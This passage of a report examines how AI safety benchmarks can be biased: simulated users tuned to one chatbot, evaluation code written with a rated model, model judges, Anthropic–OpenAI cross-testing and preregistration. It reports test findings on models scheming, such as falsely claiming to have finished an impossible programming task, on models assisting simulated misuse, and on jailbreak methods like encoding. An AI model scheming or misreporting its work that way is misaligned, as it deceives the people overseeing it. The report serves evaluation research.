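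Flattery doesn't sway chatbot B, but it stops taking the suicide risk into account as soon as a user changes the subject. The worker in the third draft never changes the subject, so B passes. If the group had tried its drafts on B, it might have ended up with a worker who starts talking about football, and A would have passed. Both workers are believable, and a clinician who read either conversation would have no reason to object.

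Because each draft of the persona builds on the last, this process can fit one model more closely than choosing among finished items does. Once flattery has worked on A, the group will probably try more of it. After ten rounds, the persona may exploit several of A's weaknesses and none of B's.

Small differences of this kind grow over a long conversation. Suppose A and B each mishandled 2 per cent of their replies to the original worker, and the new persona raises A's rate to 4 per cent but doesn't affect B's. Assume that replies are independent and that one bad reply fails the whole conversation. A then fails 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34 per cent, of conversations with ten replies, and B fails 18 per cent. With 20 replies, the figures are 56 and 33 per cent, so a gap of 2 points per reply has become a gap of 23 points per conversation. The gap peaks at about 25 points with 34 replies, then shrinks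 as both chatbots come to mishandle at least one reply in nearly every conversation.

Replies in a real conversation aren't independent. If a chatbot is either fooled by a persona immediately or never fooled, extra turns make no difference. But a simulated user that adapts can build on A's first slip by asking for more, while B gives it nothing to build on. The scoring also matters, because Juneja and Lomidze report the share of replies that were harmful, which would stay at 4 per cent for A and 2 per cent for B however long they talked.

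### Changing only the simulated user

The model that plays the user can affect the score even when its instructions stay the same. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had GPT-5.5 act as the agent on 375 customer-service tasks from a phone company, an airline, a shop and a bank, with each of seven models playing the customer. The table gives the agent's average score out of 100 and the percentage of conversations in which the simulated customer followed all of its instructions.

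| Model playing the customer | Agent's score, all four areas | Agent's score, airline | Agent's score, retail | Customer followed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 77.9 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7 | 84.0 | 76.3 | 84.5 |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0 | 88.0 | 72.8 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0 | 80.0 | 71.9 | 75.2 |
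| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4 | 64.0 | 58.8 | 59.9 |

The agent's overall score varied by 15.2 points depending on who played the customer. Some of that variation is luck, because each pairing attempted each task only once. But if the seven customers had been equally easy to serve, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would have averaged no more than about six points.

This shows that a score depends on the simulated user, but not that a ranking does, because Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent. If GPT-5.4 mini plays a difficult customer with every agent, it lowers all their scores and may not change their ranking. Testing several agents with several simulated users would show whether rankings also depend on the simulated user. The tasks were also about bookings and refunds rather than safety.

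The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, such as opening with a name and phone number. This saved the agent some work but hardly changed its score. The same fault could matter more in a safety test, because if the warehouse worker mentions suicide in the first message, the chatbot no longer has to notice the hints. The evidence from SAFE-Teen is mildly reassuring. On the five criteria that Mock and colleagues compared, how much the teenager disclosed made less difference than how the teenager responded to help or limits.

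Simulated users can also drift away from their personas. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models detailed personas and tested whether they kept to them when the task didn't mention the relevant trait. In one chat task, the model plays a vegan who asks for dinner ideas, and a scripted assistant keeps suggesting fish. The best model stayed in character in 80.7 per cent of the chat tasks and the worst in 42.0 per cent. Chat was the hardest of the four settings for 15 of the 20 models.

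GPT-5.6 Terra, which played the teenagers in SAFE-Teen, reached 60.1 per cent. Its job in SAFE-Teen was easier because its instructions specified how the teenager should respond at each point. Still, a simulated user that gives in too easily could favour insistent chatbots. If the worker's persona refuses professional help, a chatbot that suggests it five times may persuade the simulated worker, when a real person might have logged off after the third suggestion.

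### Realism and effect

Builders tune simulated users for realism, to make them behave more like real users, or for effect, to make the tested models fail more often. One edit can do both. In the invented example, the simulated user talking to chatbot C kept saying thank you and leaving after two messages, so the group told it to stay. This gave C more chances to fail, but it made the simulated user more realistic only if most distressed people stay longer.

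Records of real conversations can show which it was. In *PersonaForge*, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 16,000 sessions between people and AI agents before designing their simulated users. About three-quarters of the sessions had more than one message from the user, and users corrected the agent in 38.7 per cent of those longer sessions. Only 0.8 per cent of follow-up messages ran past 1,500 characters, so they flagged longer simulated messages as suspect. They could set that limit without knowing how any rated model would score.

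Even real records can reflect the particular model that users were talking to. Half of the sessions came from an assistant that the researchers' organisation had deployed. People correct an assistant more often when it makes more mistakes, so a simulated user that copies the correction rate from those records may correct a better assistant too often. To avoid this, builders could copy how users respond to a given kind of mistake, rather than how often they correct the assistant overall.

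Records of people in distress are harder to obtain, so builders usually ask experts instead. For SAFE-Teen, four clinicians rated ten conversations without knowing which of two models had played the teenager. They called GPT-5.6 Terra "very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings and GPT-5.4 Mini in 4 of 12. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the choice between the two models didn't depend on how often the chatbots failed. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that no teenagers checked the messages.

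*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) illustrates a further weakness of expert ratings. Its builders chose Claude Sonnet 5 to play the user because five experts, who didn't know which model was which, found it the most realistic of six. They then gave it a hidden goal of making the tested model fail, and told it to persist and change tactics when an attempt didn't work. In a sample of 86 conversations, experts rated the user as somewhat or very realistic in 81 per cent, and found significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71 per cent.

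Those two results are compatible because experts who rate a conversation as realistic are judging whether it could happen, not how often it does. A persona that the group tuned for its effect on A can therefore rate highly for realism even if the resulting test is unfair to A. Using the failure rate as an estimate for ordinary use would require evidence of how often real users behave that way.

Training a simulated user for realism doesn't guarantee that it will be realistic either. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play psychotherapy patients. They rewarded it when its conversations reflected the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour in the patient's profile, and the reward didn't depend on making another model fail. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees gave it an average of 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity, the highest of four simulators,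 but only 3.87 for staying in role, where the best of the other three scored 4.47. Li and colleagues caution that such ratings don't show that real patients' minds work the way their model assumes.

### Fixed scripts and users that adapt

A fixed script avoids some of these problems. It sends every model the same messages in the same order, so no model gets an easier test because the simulated user pressed it less. But the script may already fit one model. Suppose the group records the worker's conversation with A and sends the worker's half to B. The fourth message is "No, I haven't told my sister", because A asked about family. B asked about medication, so the message makes no sense as an answer, and B may do badly for that reason alone.

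Writing the script without any model avoids that advantage, but the messages will still stop making sense once a chatbot asks something unexpected. Scripts therefore work best for short exchanges.

Lv and colleagues compared adaptive users with recorded ones as training material rather than as tests. A model trained on conversations with adaptive users scored 80.3 per cent on their benchmark, and the same model trained on recorded users scored 75.6 per cent. The benchmark uses adaptive users, which may have favoured the model trained with them, so the result is weak evidence about which kind of user makes a fairer test.

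A simulated user that adapts during a conversation gives each chatbot a somewhat different test, but this isn't benchmark tuning as long as every chatbot faces the same persona, instructions and user model. In SAFE-Teen, a simulated teenager could push back on a limit only if the chatbot had set one. A chatbot that never refuses never faces that pressure, though it will presumably fail for other reasons.

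In ImpactBench, the simulated user must pursue a set aim at certain turns, such as stressing a deadline or disputing the last reply, but it chooses its own words. When the builders repeated conversations, the repeats covered different aims 6.1 per cent of the time with these set aims and 18.9 per cent of the time without them. But if a group writes the set aims after seeing where model A gives way, it has tuned them to A.

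ImpactBench also measured the effect of its instructions to seek failures. The three models in the trial failed 39.8 per cent of the time with the instructions and 35.9 per cent without them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to 12.0 points, so the instructions may have had no effect or a large one. The combined figure also can't show whether they raised one model's failure rate more than the others'.

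Builders who want to tune a persona for effect and still compare models can run a separate search for each model. They would start from the same persona, revise it against A and B separately for the same number of rounds, and then test each model in new runs with its final version. In the invented example, A would face the flattering worker and B the one who talks about football. Each added model requires another search, and the result measures only how easily someone can find a weakness in each model. OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak test follows a similar principle.

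Another option is to build personas from a grid. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes testing nine chatbots with Petri, Anthropic's tool for having one model play a user and probe another over many turns. The 30 user profiles combine each of five psychiatric vulnerabilities with each of six aims for the conversation. A group that commits to reporting the whole grid can't drop the profiles that every chatbot handled well, but it can still tune the choice of vulnerabilities and aims, or the wording of each profile.

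### Which models the builders had seen

Readers need to know which development models a persona test used to judge whether tuning might have affected it. Juneja and Lomidze give a fairly full account. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to play the users after reading trial conversations from seven models, because they wanted a model that stayed in character without repeatedly breaking off to refuse or recommend a helpline. They also wrote their labels for replies after reading 100 exchanges with Replika, and drew their personas from earlier research on companion apps, some of it about Replika.

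Replika was therefore a development model, and its known faults could have shaped the personas through both the published research and the trial. Juneja and Lomidze later ran the same nine personas and 25 scenarios on a second app, Character.ai. Its replies were harmful 35.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for Replika. If the personas had closely fitted Replika's weak points, one would expect Replika to do worse than Character.ai. Either the fit was loose, or Character.ai is so much less safe that it did worse anyway, and comparing two apps can't show which explanation is right.

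SimAI's development model is less obvious. Its simulated patients first learned from conversations in which a specially trained version of GPT-4o played the therapist. Li and colleagues then used the patients to test GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found GPT-4o the riskiest. The earlier training could have made the patients better at drawing out GPT-4o's faults, or it could have made their conversations with GPT-4o go more smoothly. GPT-4o is also more than a year older than the other two models, so it could have ranked last even without any bias.

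Li and colleagues also list the kinds of prompt that drew the riskiest replies from each of the three models. They present these lists as findings and don't describe using them to design the test. A benchmark builder who used GPT-4o's list to write the next set of simulated patients would be tuning them to draw risky replies from GPT-4o.

In some benchmarks, a model that plays the user is also one of the models being rated. This is true of Claude Sonnet 5 in ImpactBench and Claude Opus 4.6 in PersonaForge. By contrast, when Jain and Sandhu ranked models on how well they played customers, they excluded Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 because the scoring criteria drew on those models' outputs or conversations.

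## What happens when a rated model, or its maker, builds the test?

When a rated model helps build a test, the prompts and code may suit it better than they suit its rivals. In the best-documented case, this conflict of interest doesn't explain the study's main finding, but it may have raised the score of the model that helped build the test. A company's tests can make its own models look worse or better than they are, because the company looks hardest for failures in those models and also knows best how to run them.

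### A study built with one of its subjects

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked whether safety scores still hold when a model works inside a scaffold, meaning software that calls the model several times, gives it tools or splits up its task. Six models answered up to 2,617 items from four sources: BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), XSTest combined with OR-Bench (refusals), and a set of questions about sycophancy. Each model answered in four ways:

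- a plain call
- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can use three simple tools
- a second copy of the model that criticises the first answer
- map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results

Across 60,112 scored answers, the share of safe answers was 75.9 per cent with plain calls and 68.6 per cent with the map-reduce scaffold, a drop of 7.3 points. The other two scaffolds each lowered the share by 0.8 points.

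Gringras built the software for the study mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, and partly with GPT and Gemini models. A model that writes evaluation code may lay out prompts the way it reads most easily, or expect answers in the form it would use. Gringras discloses four ways this could bias the results.

| Possible bias | Safeguard | Remaining risk, according to Gringras |
|---|---|---|
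| Opus's scores distort the overall results | Repeat the analysis without Opus | Low |
| The scoring criteria favour answers like Opus's | Take the criteria from published benchmarks and use the same prompts for every model | Low |
| Small choices about prompt format, retries and reading answers suit Opus | Run every model through the same code and publish it | Medium |
| Opus looks robust because it designed the prompts | Rely on a yes-or-no outcome and on published test prompts | Low to medium |

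The same code can suit one model better than another, which weakens the third safeguard. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it settles on an answer. Gringras's code takes the last answer in a reply, not the first, and this rule raised Llama's accuracy on BBQ from 76.7 to 93.0 per cent in one condition. The choice made no material difference to the other models, so someone who tried a first-answer rule only on Opus would have had no reason to change it.

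### Answers the code couldn't read

Gringras confirmed one mismatch between the software and a model. A configuration error capped every reply at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which probably cut off some of Gemini 3 Pro's answers. The code found no valid choice in 3.0 per cent of Gemini's multiple-choice replies received through a reseller, compared with 0.6 per cent of those received through Google's services.

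These failures were most common with ReAct. ReAct lowered Gemini's multiple-choice score by 1.6 points if they count as unsafe answers, but raised it by 0.6 points if they are excluded. Removing Gemini from the study halves ReAct's overall effect, from −0.8 to −0.4 points, and the effect is no longer statistically significant.

The table shows the multiple-choice results with plain calls, as percentages. It omits Gemini, which has no sycophancy results because the wrong version of the model answered those questions.

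| Model | Unreadable answers | Safe, counting unreadable answers as unsafe | Safe, leaving them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.2 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.7 | 63.4 | 64.5 |

Opus had the fewest unreadable answers overall, as one would expect if the code suited it. Leaving out all unreadable answers cuts Opus's lead over DeepSeek from 13.2 to 11.1 points and puts DeepSeek ahead of Mistral. But with map-reduce, 5.7 per cent of Opus's answers were unreadable, the highest rate for any model in any condition, so building the code with Opus evidently didn't ensure that it could always read Opus's answers.

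A scoring program can easily count the answers it fails to read, but not the ones it misreads. In a side experiment, a hastily written scoring program looked for a single capital letter and sometimes took the pronoun "I" for the model's choice. The model gave long replies under one agent framework and single letters under another, so the error helped create a 48-point gap between the two. Gringras found the error by reading the raw replies, after a check that varied the statistical analysis had missed it. Correcting the program shrank the gap to 15 points.

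### What leaving Opus out can show

Without Opus, the drop with map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points, because Opus lost 15.5 points, more than any other model. The drop remains highly significant. The effects of ReAct and the critic shrink slightly and are no longer significant, but both were already within the two-point margin that Gringras had set for differences too small to matter.

Removing Opus from the analysis tests the overall finding about scaffolds, but it can't show whether the software inflated Opus's own score. Opus's recorded scores are 85.2 per cent with plain calls and 69.7 with map-reduce. If the software added five points in every condition, the true scores would be 80.2 and 64.7. The drop would still be 15.5 points, so the finding about map-reduce would not change.

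The models' rankings would matter to anyone using the study to choose a model. With plain calls, Opus scored 11.8 points higher than GPT-5.2, the next best of the five models with results on all four tests. Gemini's overall score of 89.6 per cent was higher than Opus's, but it excludes the sycophancy questions, on which every model did badly. On the three tests that both models took, Opus's score works out at about 94 per cent. Opus therefore came first, but it also helped to build the study, and leaving it out of the analysis can't show whether it deserved to rank first.

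Gringras argues that an advantage from the software should be roughly the same in every condition, but Opus lost 1.3 points with the critic, 2.0 with ReAct and 15.5 with map-reduce. This is weak evidence against a bias, because Opus's score would also drop sharply with map-reduce if the software suited it only when it answered plain calls. Map-reduce usually removed the answer options from the partial questions, and a separate experiment suggests that this simpler reason explains most of the drop. Putting the options back recovered about 91 per cent of Opus's loss on 200 items.

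The finding that Opus is unusually robust may be the one most exposed to the conflict of interest. When Gringras added instructions to check answers aggressively for bias, accuracy on BBQ fell by 2.3 points for Opus and by 4.0 to 22.0 points for the other five models. Opus may resist such pressure better, or it may follow instructions better when it helped design them. Gringras treats Opus's robustness as a hypothesis until someone confirms it independently.

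To find out whether Opus's score was inflated, a second team could build the software with another model and test the same six models. Gringras calls for this kind of replication. Rerunning the published code wouldn't be enough, because it would repeat the same choices. Suppose Opus leads GPT-5.2 by 12 points in software built with Opus and by 6 in software built with GPT-5.2. If each model gains the same amount from having built the software, that gain is 3 points and Opus's real lead is 9.

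### How much the scoring method can matter

Builders also choose how to score the answers, and Gringras shows that a lot can depend on that choice. The study used Gemini 3 Flash to judge the refusal tests, while an earlier version of the paper used a program that looked for phrases typical of refusals. The two methods agreed poorly, scoring 0.35 where 1 is perfect agreement.

Gringras compared keyword scoring with the judge on five exploratory findings. Only one stayed much the same under both methods, which was that map-reduce reduced excessive refusals, by 15.3 points under keyword scoring and 13.7 under the judge. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated the other four. For example, it classed 39.3 per cent of a sample of partial answers as leaking information, compared with 4.4 per cent under the judge. It also showed a fall of 14.2 points in one measure of how DeepSeek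 handles borderline requests, where the judge showed a rise of 3.6. The keyword program tended to misclassify long reasoning as partial compliance, so its errors depended on how a model writes.

Using a model as the judge creates another conflict of interest. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, belongs to the same family as one of the rated models, and judges can prefer their own family's answers. Opus rescored a sample that included some of its own answers. The two judges agreed on 95.4 per cent of the other models' answers but only about 91.6 per cent of Opus's, a figure calculated from the published totals. Opus may have scored its own answers too leniently, Gemini may have misclassified them, or they may have been harder to classify.

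Opus also checked the verdicts on 30 open-ended answers about social bias and found none that were too lenient. As Gringras says, people who didn't know which model wrote each answer would provide a stronger check.

### Questions written by a model

An earlier Claude model wrote the study's sycophancy questions. They come from a collection of more than 150 model-written tests that Anthropic released in 2022. In each question, a user describes their views and then asks for an opinion, and the model passes if it doesn't simply agree. Gringras warns that Opus might have an advantage or a disadvantage on these questions unrelated to how sycophantic it is.

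The results fit either possibility. On the 500 multiple-choice questions, Opus came first of five models, passing 49.0 per cent, with GPT-5.2 second at 42.5. In an experiment with 70 questions, GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 57.1 to 42.1 per cent. When the models answered those 70 in their own words, Opus led by 75.0 to 60.0. The ranking changed with the format and the sample. Without questions from another author, nobody can tell how the Claude model's authorship affected the results.

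Gringras also used 500 factual questions about AI from the same collection. Each had two options, and Opus got 49.2 per cent right with plain calls, about the rate expected from guessing. So later Claude models don't necessarily do well on questions that a Claude model wrote.

A model that writes a safety test could still have an advantage on it, because it can include only dangers that it recognises. Suppose A and B each refuse 90 per cent of a broad set of harmful requests but miss different ones. If A writes 500 harmful requests, it will mostly leave out the kinds it doesn't recognise as harmful. It might then refuse 490 of the 500, while B refuses 450. A would look eight percentage points safer than B, although the two are equally safe. Choosing items that A fails would bias the test against A, whereas this bias favours A and could arise even if nobody had run A on the questions.

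To measure the effect, researchers could have models A and B each write a test from the same instructions, then give both tests to both models. Suppose A fails 10 per cent of its own test and B fails 15 per cent, while A fails 14 per cent of B's test and B fails 11 per cent. A leads by five points on its own test and trails by three on B's. If writing the test helps both models equally, it shifts the gap by four points in the author's favour, and A is really one point safer than B. The same people or an unrelated model would need to score all the answers, or the result would mix the effect of authorship with the judge's preferences.

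This comparison would be useful for tools that generate tests automatically. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that writes scenarios for any behaviour a researcher specifies, and reports results for 16 models. The paper reports that the tool's scores correlate strongly with the team's own hand labels and reliably separate ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. That is good evidence that the tool detects misbehaviour, but it doesn't show whether the scenarios are equally hard for different companies' models.

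### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, because differences in access and its familiarity with its own models made a fair comparison difficult.

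Anthropic acknowledged similar problems in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, according to a summary of the report. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results. Most of its tests ran the models through text-based software that didn't follow the recommended practice for OpenAI's models, which may have held back the reasoning models. Some tests also involved writing the start of a model's reply, which OpenAI doesn't let outside users do.

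The table shows which company's models each test was likely to disadvantage, and what happened.

| Test | Possible source of bias | Likely to disadvantage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: conflicting instructions | Testers found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models | OpenAI | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 |
| OpenAI: scheming | Almost all scenarios developed against OpenAI's small reasoning models | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies |
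| OpenAI: jailbreaks | Automatic grader misread subtle refusals | Anthropic | Claude models behind o3 and o4-mini |
| Anthropic: alignment tests | Claude models did much of the scoring, and the software may not have suited OpenAI's models | OpenAI | o3 ahead of Opus 4 on most measures, but o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to assist misuse |

People created the first test's messages by talking to particular OpenAI models until they found ones that worked, and OpenAI then sent the same messages to every model. OpenAI says this made Claude's good result "expected". But the Claude models also matched or slightly beat o3 at the related skill of keeping a secret phrase hidden, so their lead may be partly real.

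The scheming test had 13 scenarios, such as one that tempts an agent to claim falsely that it has finished an impossible programming task. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did poorly. OpenAI's models didn't do consistently worse than Claude, even though the scenarios were developed to make a related model, o3-mini, misbehave. The weaknesses that the scenarios exploited may not have carried over to the newer models. OpenAI didn't include o3-mini in the comparison, so the results don't show how much developing the scenarios against that model lowered its own score.

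The jailbreak test shows how a company's grader can disadvantage another company's models. One prompt asked for help hiding a landlord's discrimination against tenants. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 explained how to choose tenants lawfully, using the same criteria for everyone, and the grader failed it. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. After reading many of the replies, OpenAI concluded that these errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models.

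Using identical conditions can also put a company's own models at a disadvantage. In another test, a model had to act as a maths tutor and not give away the answers. OpenAI left out developer instructions, a separate level of instructions that its models accept and Claude models lack. With those instructions, o3's score rose above 98 per cent and GPT-4.1's above 75 per cent. Leaving them out made the comparison more direct but less like how businesses can use OpenAI's models.

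Anthropic's scoring and software should have favoured Claude, yet Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than Opus 4 on most measures. It also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, including drug synthesis and attack planning. A bias towards Claude could have exaggerated that difference but probably didn't create it, because OpenAI also found those two models easier to jailbreak. VentureBeat reported that both companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 more open to misuse than reasoning models.

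The companies' results differ most for o4-mini. OpenAI found it more resistant to jailbreaks than the Claude models, at least before allowing for the grader's errors, while Anthropic found it much more willing to assist misuse. Each result favours the company that ran the test, but the tests also measured different things. OpenAI's jailbreaks disguised harmful requests through methods such as translation or encoding. In Anthropic's tests, o4-mini often assisted after little more than a direct request.

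Anthropic has continued to include competitors' models in its tests. In July 2026, it published simulations of harmful compliance and misaligned behaviour that it had run on six of its own models and eight from five other developers. If another developer wrote its own scenarios for the same behaviours and ran them on the same 14 models, comparing the two sets of results would give an estimate of any advantage that models have on their own developer's tests.

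## How much does preregistration help?

Preregistration is a public, dated commitment to a study's design and analysis before anyone sees the results. It makes changing a rubric or dropping inconvenient conversations after the final run harder to do and easier for readers to notice. It can't undo earlier choices, so if a group fits a test to chatbot A and then registers it, the test is still fitted to A.

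### The record in medicine and psychology

A clinical trial's registration names the main outcome in advance, such as deaths within a year. If the published paper reports days in hospital instead, anyone can look up the entry and see the switch. An entry with no matching paper suggests that the researchers never published their results. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry that opened in 2000, now holds more than half a million entries (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*).

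Psychologists took up the practice later, as evidence grew that many of their findings were unreliable. In a project published in 2015, researchers repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. While 97 per cent of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, only 36 per cent of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe a similar project in cancer biology. Its team reproduced 50 of 193 experiments, with effects 85 per cent smaller on average, and none of the original papers came with a protocol detailed enough to work from.

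There is less evidence that preregistration solves the problem. Vaccaro cites early studies in which registered research tended to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if registration stops people searching for a significant result. But Van den Akker and colleagues (2024), whom Vaccaro also cites, found neither pattern when they compared registered psychology studies with similar unregistered ones, although the registered studies had larger samples.

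Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because researchers choose whether to register. Those who do may be more careful, or may be testing ideas they are less sure of. Some of the comparisons also involve Registered Reports, which a journal accepts based on the study plan, before the results exist. Accepting papers this way would raise the share of published null results even if registration did not change how people analysed their data.

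### Thousands of ways to run one experiment

Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents need preregistration even more than experiments on people do. Both involve many choices by the researcher, but another run with an AI agent takes seconds and costs pennies, so the researcher can try far more of those choices.

Vaccaro lists 31 such choices, from picking a model to deciding which pilot studies to mention. Many appeared in earlier examples, such as rewording a prompt or changing how the code reads an answer. Others are easier to miss, such as allowing the model more reasoning in one condition than in another, or retrying failed replies only where a retry helps the result.

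To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates towards it. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes 2,430 versions, each of which a researcher could defend. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as a check that the finding was robust.

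The full range probably exaggerates the danger. Chance alone would produce some of the gap between the highest and lowest of 2,430 results, and part of the spread comes from real differences between models, which a benchmark would report separately. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration and makes no claim about whether models show anchoring.

Under Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers report exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the judge's instructions and the rules for handling refusals. For benchmark tuning, the most useful requirement is that they also report how many prompts they tried in pilot work, on which models, and whether the results shaped their final hypotheses. Vaccaro notes that trying 15 prompts before settling on one isn't misconduct, but readers should know about it because the researcher may have kept the prompt that gave the expected answer.

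### What a safety benchmark could register

Vaccaro wrote the template for behavioural experiments, but it needs only modest changes for a safety benchmark. The builders would commit to the following before the final run.

| Part of the benchmark | What to register |
|---|---|
| Items | The complete list, or a digital fingerprint of the file if the items must stay secret |
| Personas | Their full text, the version of the model that plays the user, and the number of turns |
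| Rubric | Every criterion, the pass mark, and any adjustment for length |
| Judge | The exact model version and its instructions |
| Exclusions | What makes a conversation invalid, how many retries it gets, and how unreadable replies count |
| Models | Exact versions and settings, with a rule for adding later releases |
| Corrections | Who looks for errors, in which results, and what happens when they find one |
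| Development history | Every draft, the models it ran on, and what changed as a result |

A group that can't decide between two rubrics can register both and report both sets of scores. Vaccaro suggests the same for prompts and models, provided the researchers publish every result they planned to collect.

To avoid investigating only surprising scores, a group could commit to checking the same number of passes and failures from every model. For the invented test of chatbots talking to people in distress, a short entry might read:

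> Between 4 and 8 May, we will run chatbots A, B, C and D three times each on the 60 attached conversations. We have also attached the exact model versions, personas, rubric, judge instructions and code, and we will not change them. A conversation is invalid only if the simulated user starts speaking as the assistant or sends an empty message. We will rerun invalid conversations up to twice, and if one is still invalid, we will leave that item out for all four chatbots. Two clinicians will check 20 passes and 20 failures from each chatbot without knowing which chatbot produced them. If they find a fault in the rubric or code, we will rescore all four chatbots and publish both sets of scores. We ran two drafts of the benchmark on A, B and C, and none on D. After the first draft, we replaced 35 items that A, B and C had all passed. We also rewrote the helpline criterion because of B's replies,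 told the simulated user to stay longer because of its conversations with C, and raised the length limit because A's replies were cut off.

A reader learns from the last paragraph that D is the only held-out model, but not how much of D's lead to subtract. The amount depends on how far D shares the weaknesses of A, B and C, which the group hasn't measured.

In Vaccaro's template, researchers also confirm that they haven't begun collecting data. This group couldn't honestly do so, since it has already run two drafts on three of the four chatbots. A benchmark entry therefore needs a separate statement for each rated model.

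### One study's registration history

Gringras's study of how scaffolds affect safety scores is a good test case because it had two registrations and Gringras discloses many departures from them. The table lists the main ones.

| Registered plan | What Gringras did |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy questions from a set about the model itself | Replaced them with opinion questions, through an addendum |
| A language model judges refusals | Used a keyword program in an earlier version of the paper, then returned to the registered judge |
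| A statistical model that lets items differ in difficulty | Used a simpler model, because the registered one wouldn't converge |
| A limit of 2,048 tokens for replies in scaffolds | Set a limit of 1,024 by mistake |
| Five rated models | Added a sixth, Mistral Large 2 |
| A robustness check with 1,000 to 2,000 combinations of analytic choices | Ran 18 combinations in the main check and 384 in an exploratory one |
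| A second phase with new items, set exclusions and set tests | Reused items from the main study, excluded nothing and didn't run the tests |

The most basic error was in the sycophancy questions. One of them asked whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. A wrong answer shows ignorance rather than flattery. Gringras switched to opinion questions and kept the original ones as a comparison with no safety content.

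That was a sensible repair, and readers can see it in the addendum. But registration didn't prevent the mistake, because registries don't check whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Gringras had also begun collecting data with the old questions before replacing them. A less scrupulous researcher could have tried several new sets of questions and registered the one with the most striking results.

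Registration was more useful for scoring refusals. The keyword program had proved unreliable, and the registered plan gave Gringras a fixed method to go back to. Without the plan, readers couldn't have told whether Gringras switched to the judge because that was the original method or because its results looked better. However, an earlier version of the paper still used the wrong method despite the registered plan.

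Registration also exposed predictions that failed. Gringras had predicted that scaffolds wouldn't affect scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, but map-reduce lowered them by 19.3 points. Gringras also predicted that adding a critic would make models refuse more harmless requests, but the refusal rate rose by only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. In an unregistered paper, the author could have left out the failed predictions or presented the TruthfulQA result as expected.

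The second phase tested whether stronger instructions to look out for bias or misconceptions change a model's answers. Its registration called for items that weren't in the main study, but all 600 came from that study. Gringras therefore calls the results descriptive and doesn't claim to have confirmed anything. Readers can still check the results against the registration, which set a margin of 3 points for the mildest instructions. The paper reports that these instructions moved scores on the social bias test by less than 4 points in every model. GPT-5.2's score fell by 3.4 points, which exceeds the registered margin.

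Pilot results had also shaped the second phase. Before registering the predictions for that phase, Gringras had tried the instructions on three of the six models in the final comparison (DeepSeek, Opus and GPT-5.2). Gringras acknowledges that this makes the predictions less impressive. If the registration had left out the pilot history, the predictions would have looked like forecasts about untested models.

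A list of departures can itself contain errors. The list in an earlier version of the paper described the ReAct scaffold as having no tools, although the registration named three. According to the October 2026 revision, it had those three. The earlier version also stated that switching to the simpler statistical model didn't change the estimates. According to the revision, Gringras never fitted a matching version of the registered model and so can't compare the two models' estimates. Readers can find such discrepancies only if the registration, the code and the successive versions are all public.

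Preregistration gives readers dated evidence that criteria were set before the results were seen, and the parts of the study that Gringras didn't register lack that evidence. The earlier version described 18 checks on the scoring and software as "pre-specified". According to the revision, no independent, dated record shows that anyone set the criteria for the scoring checks before looking at the samples. The claim may be true, but readers can't verify it.

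### Registering a test that already fits

Suppose the group again keeps only the items A failed, but now registers them with the rubric and the code, then runs A and the equally safe B as planned. A still looks ten points worse. Anyone can reproduce the gap, but it comes from the choice of items.

Preregistration helps with the part of the bias that comes from luck. The group commits to reporting a fresh run, so it can't report the one it used to choose the items. If it picked the version with the most failures from 20 drafts, the fresh run also removes most of the exaggeration caused by that choice.

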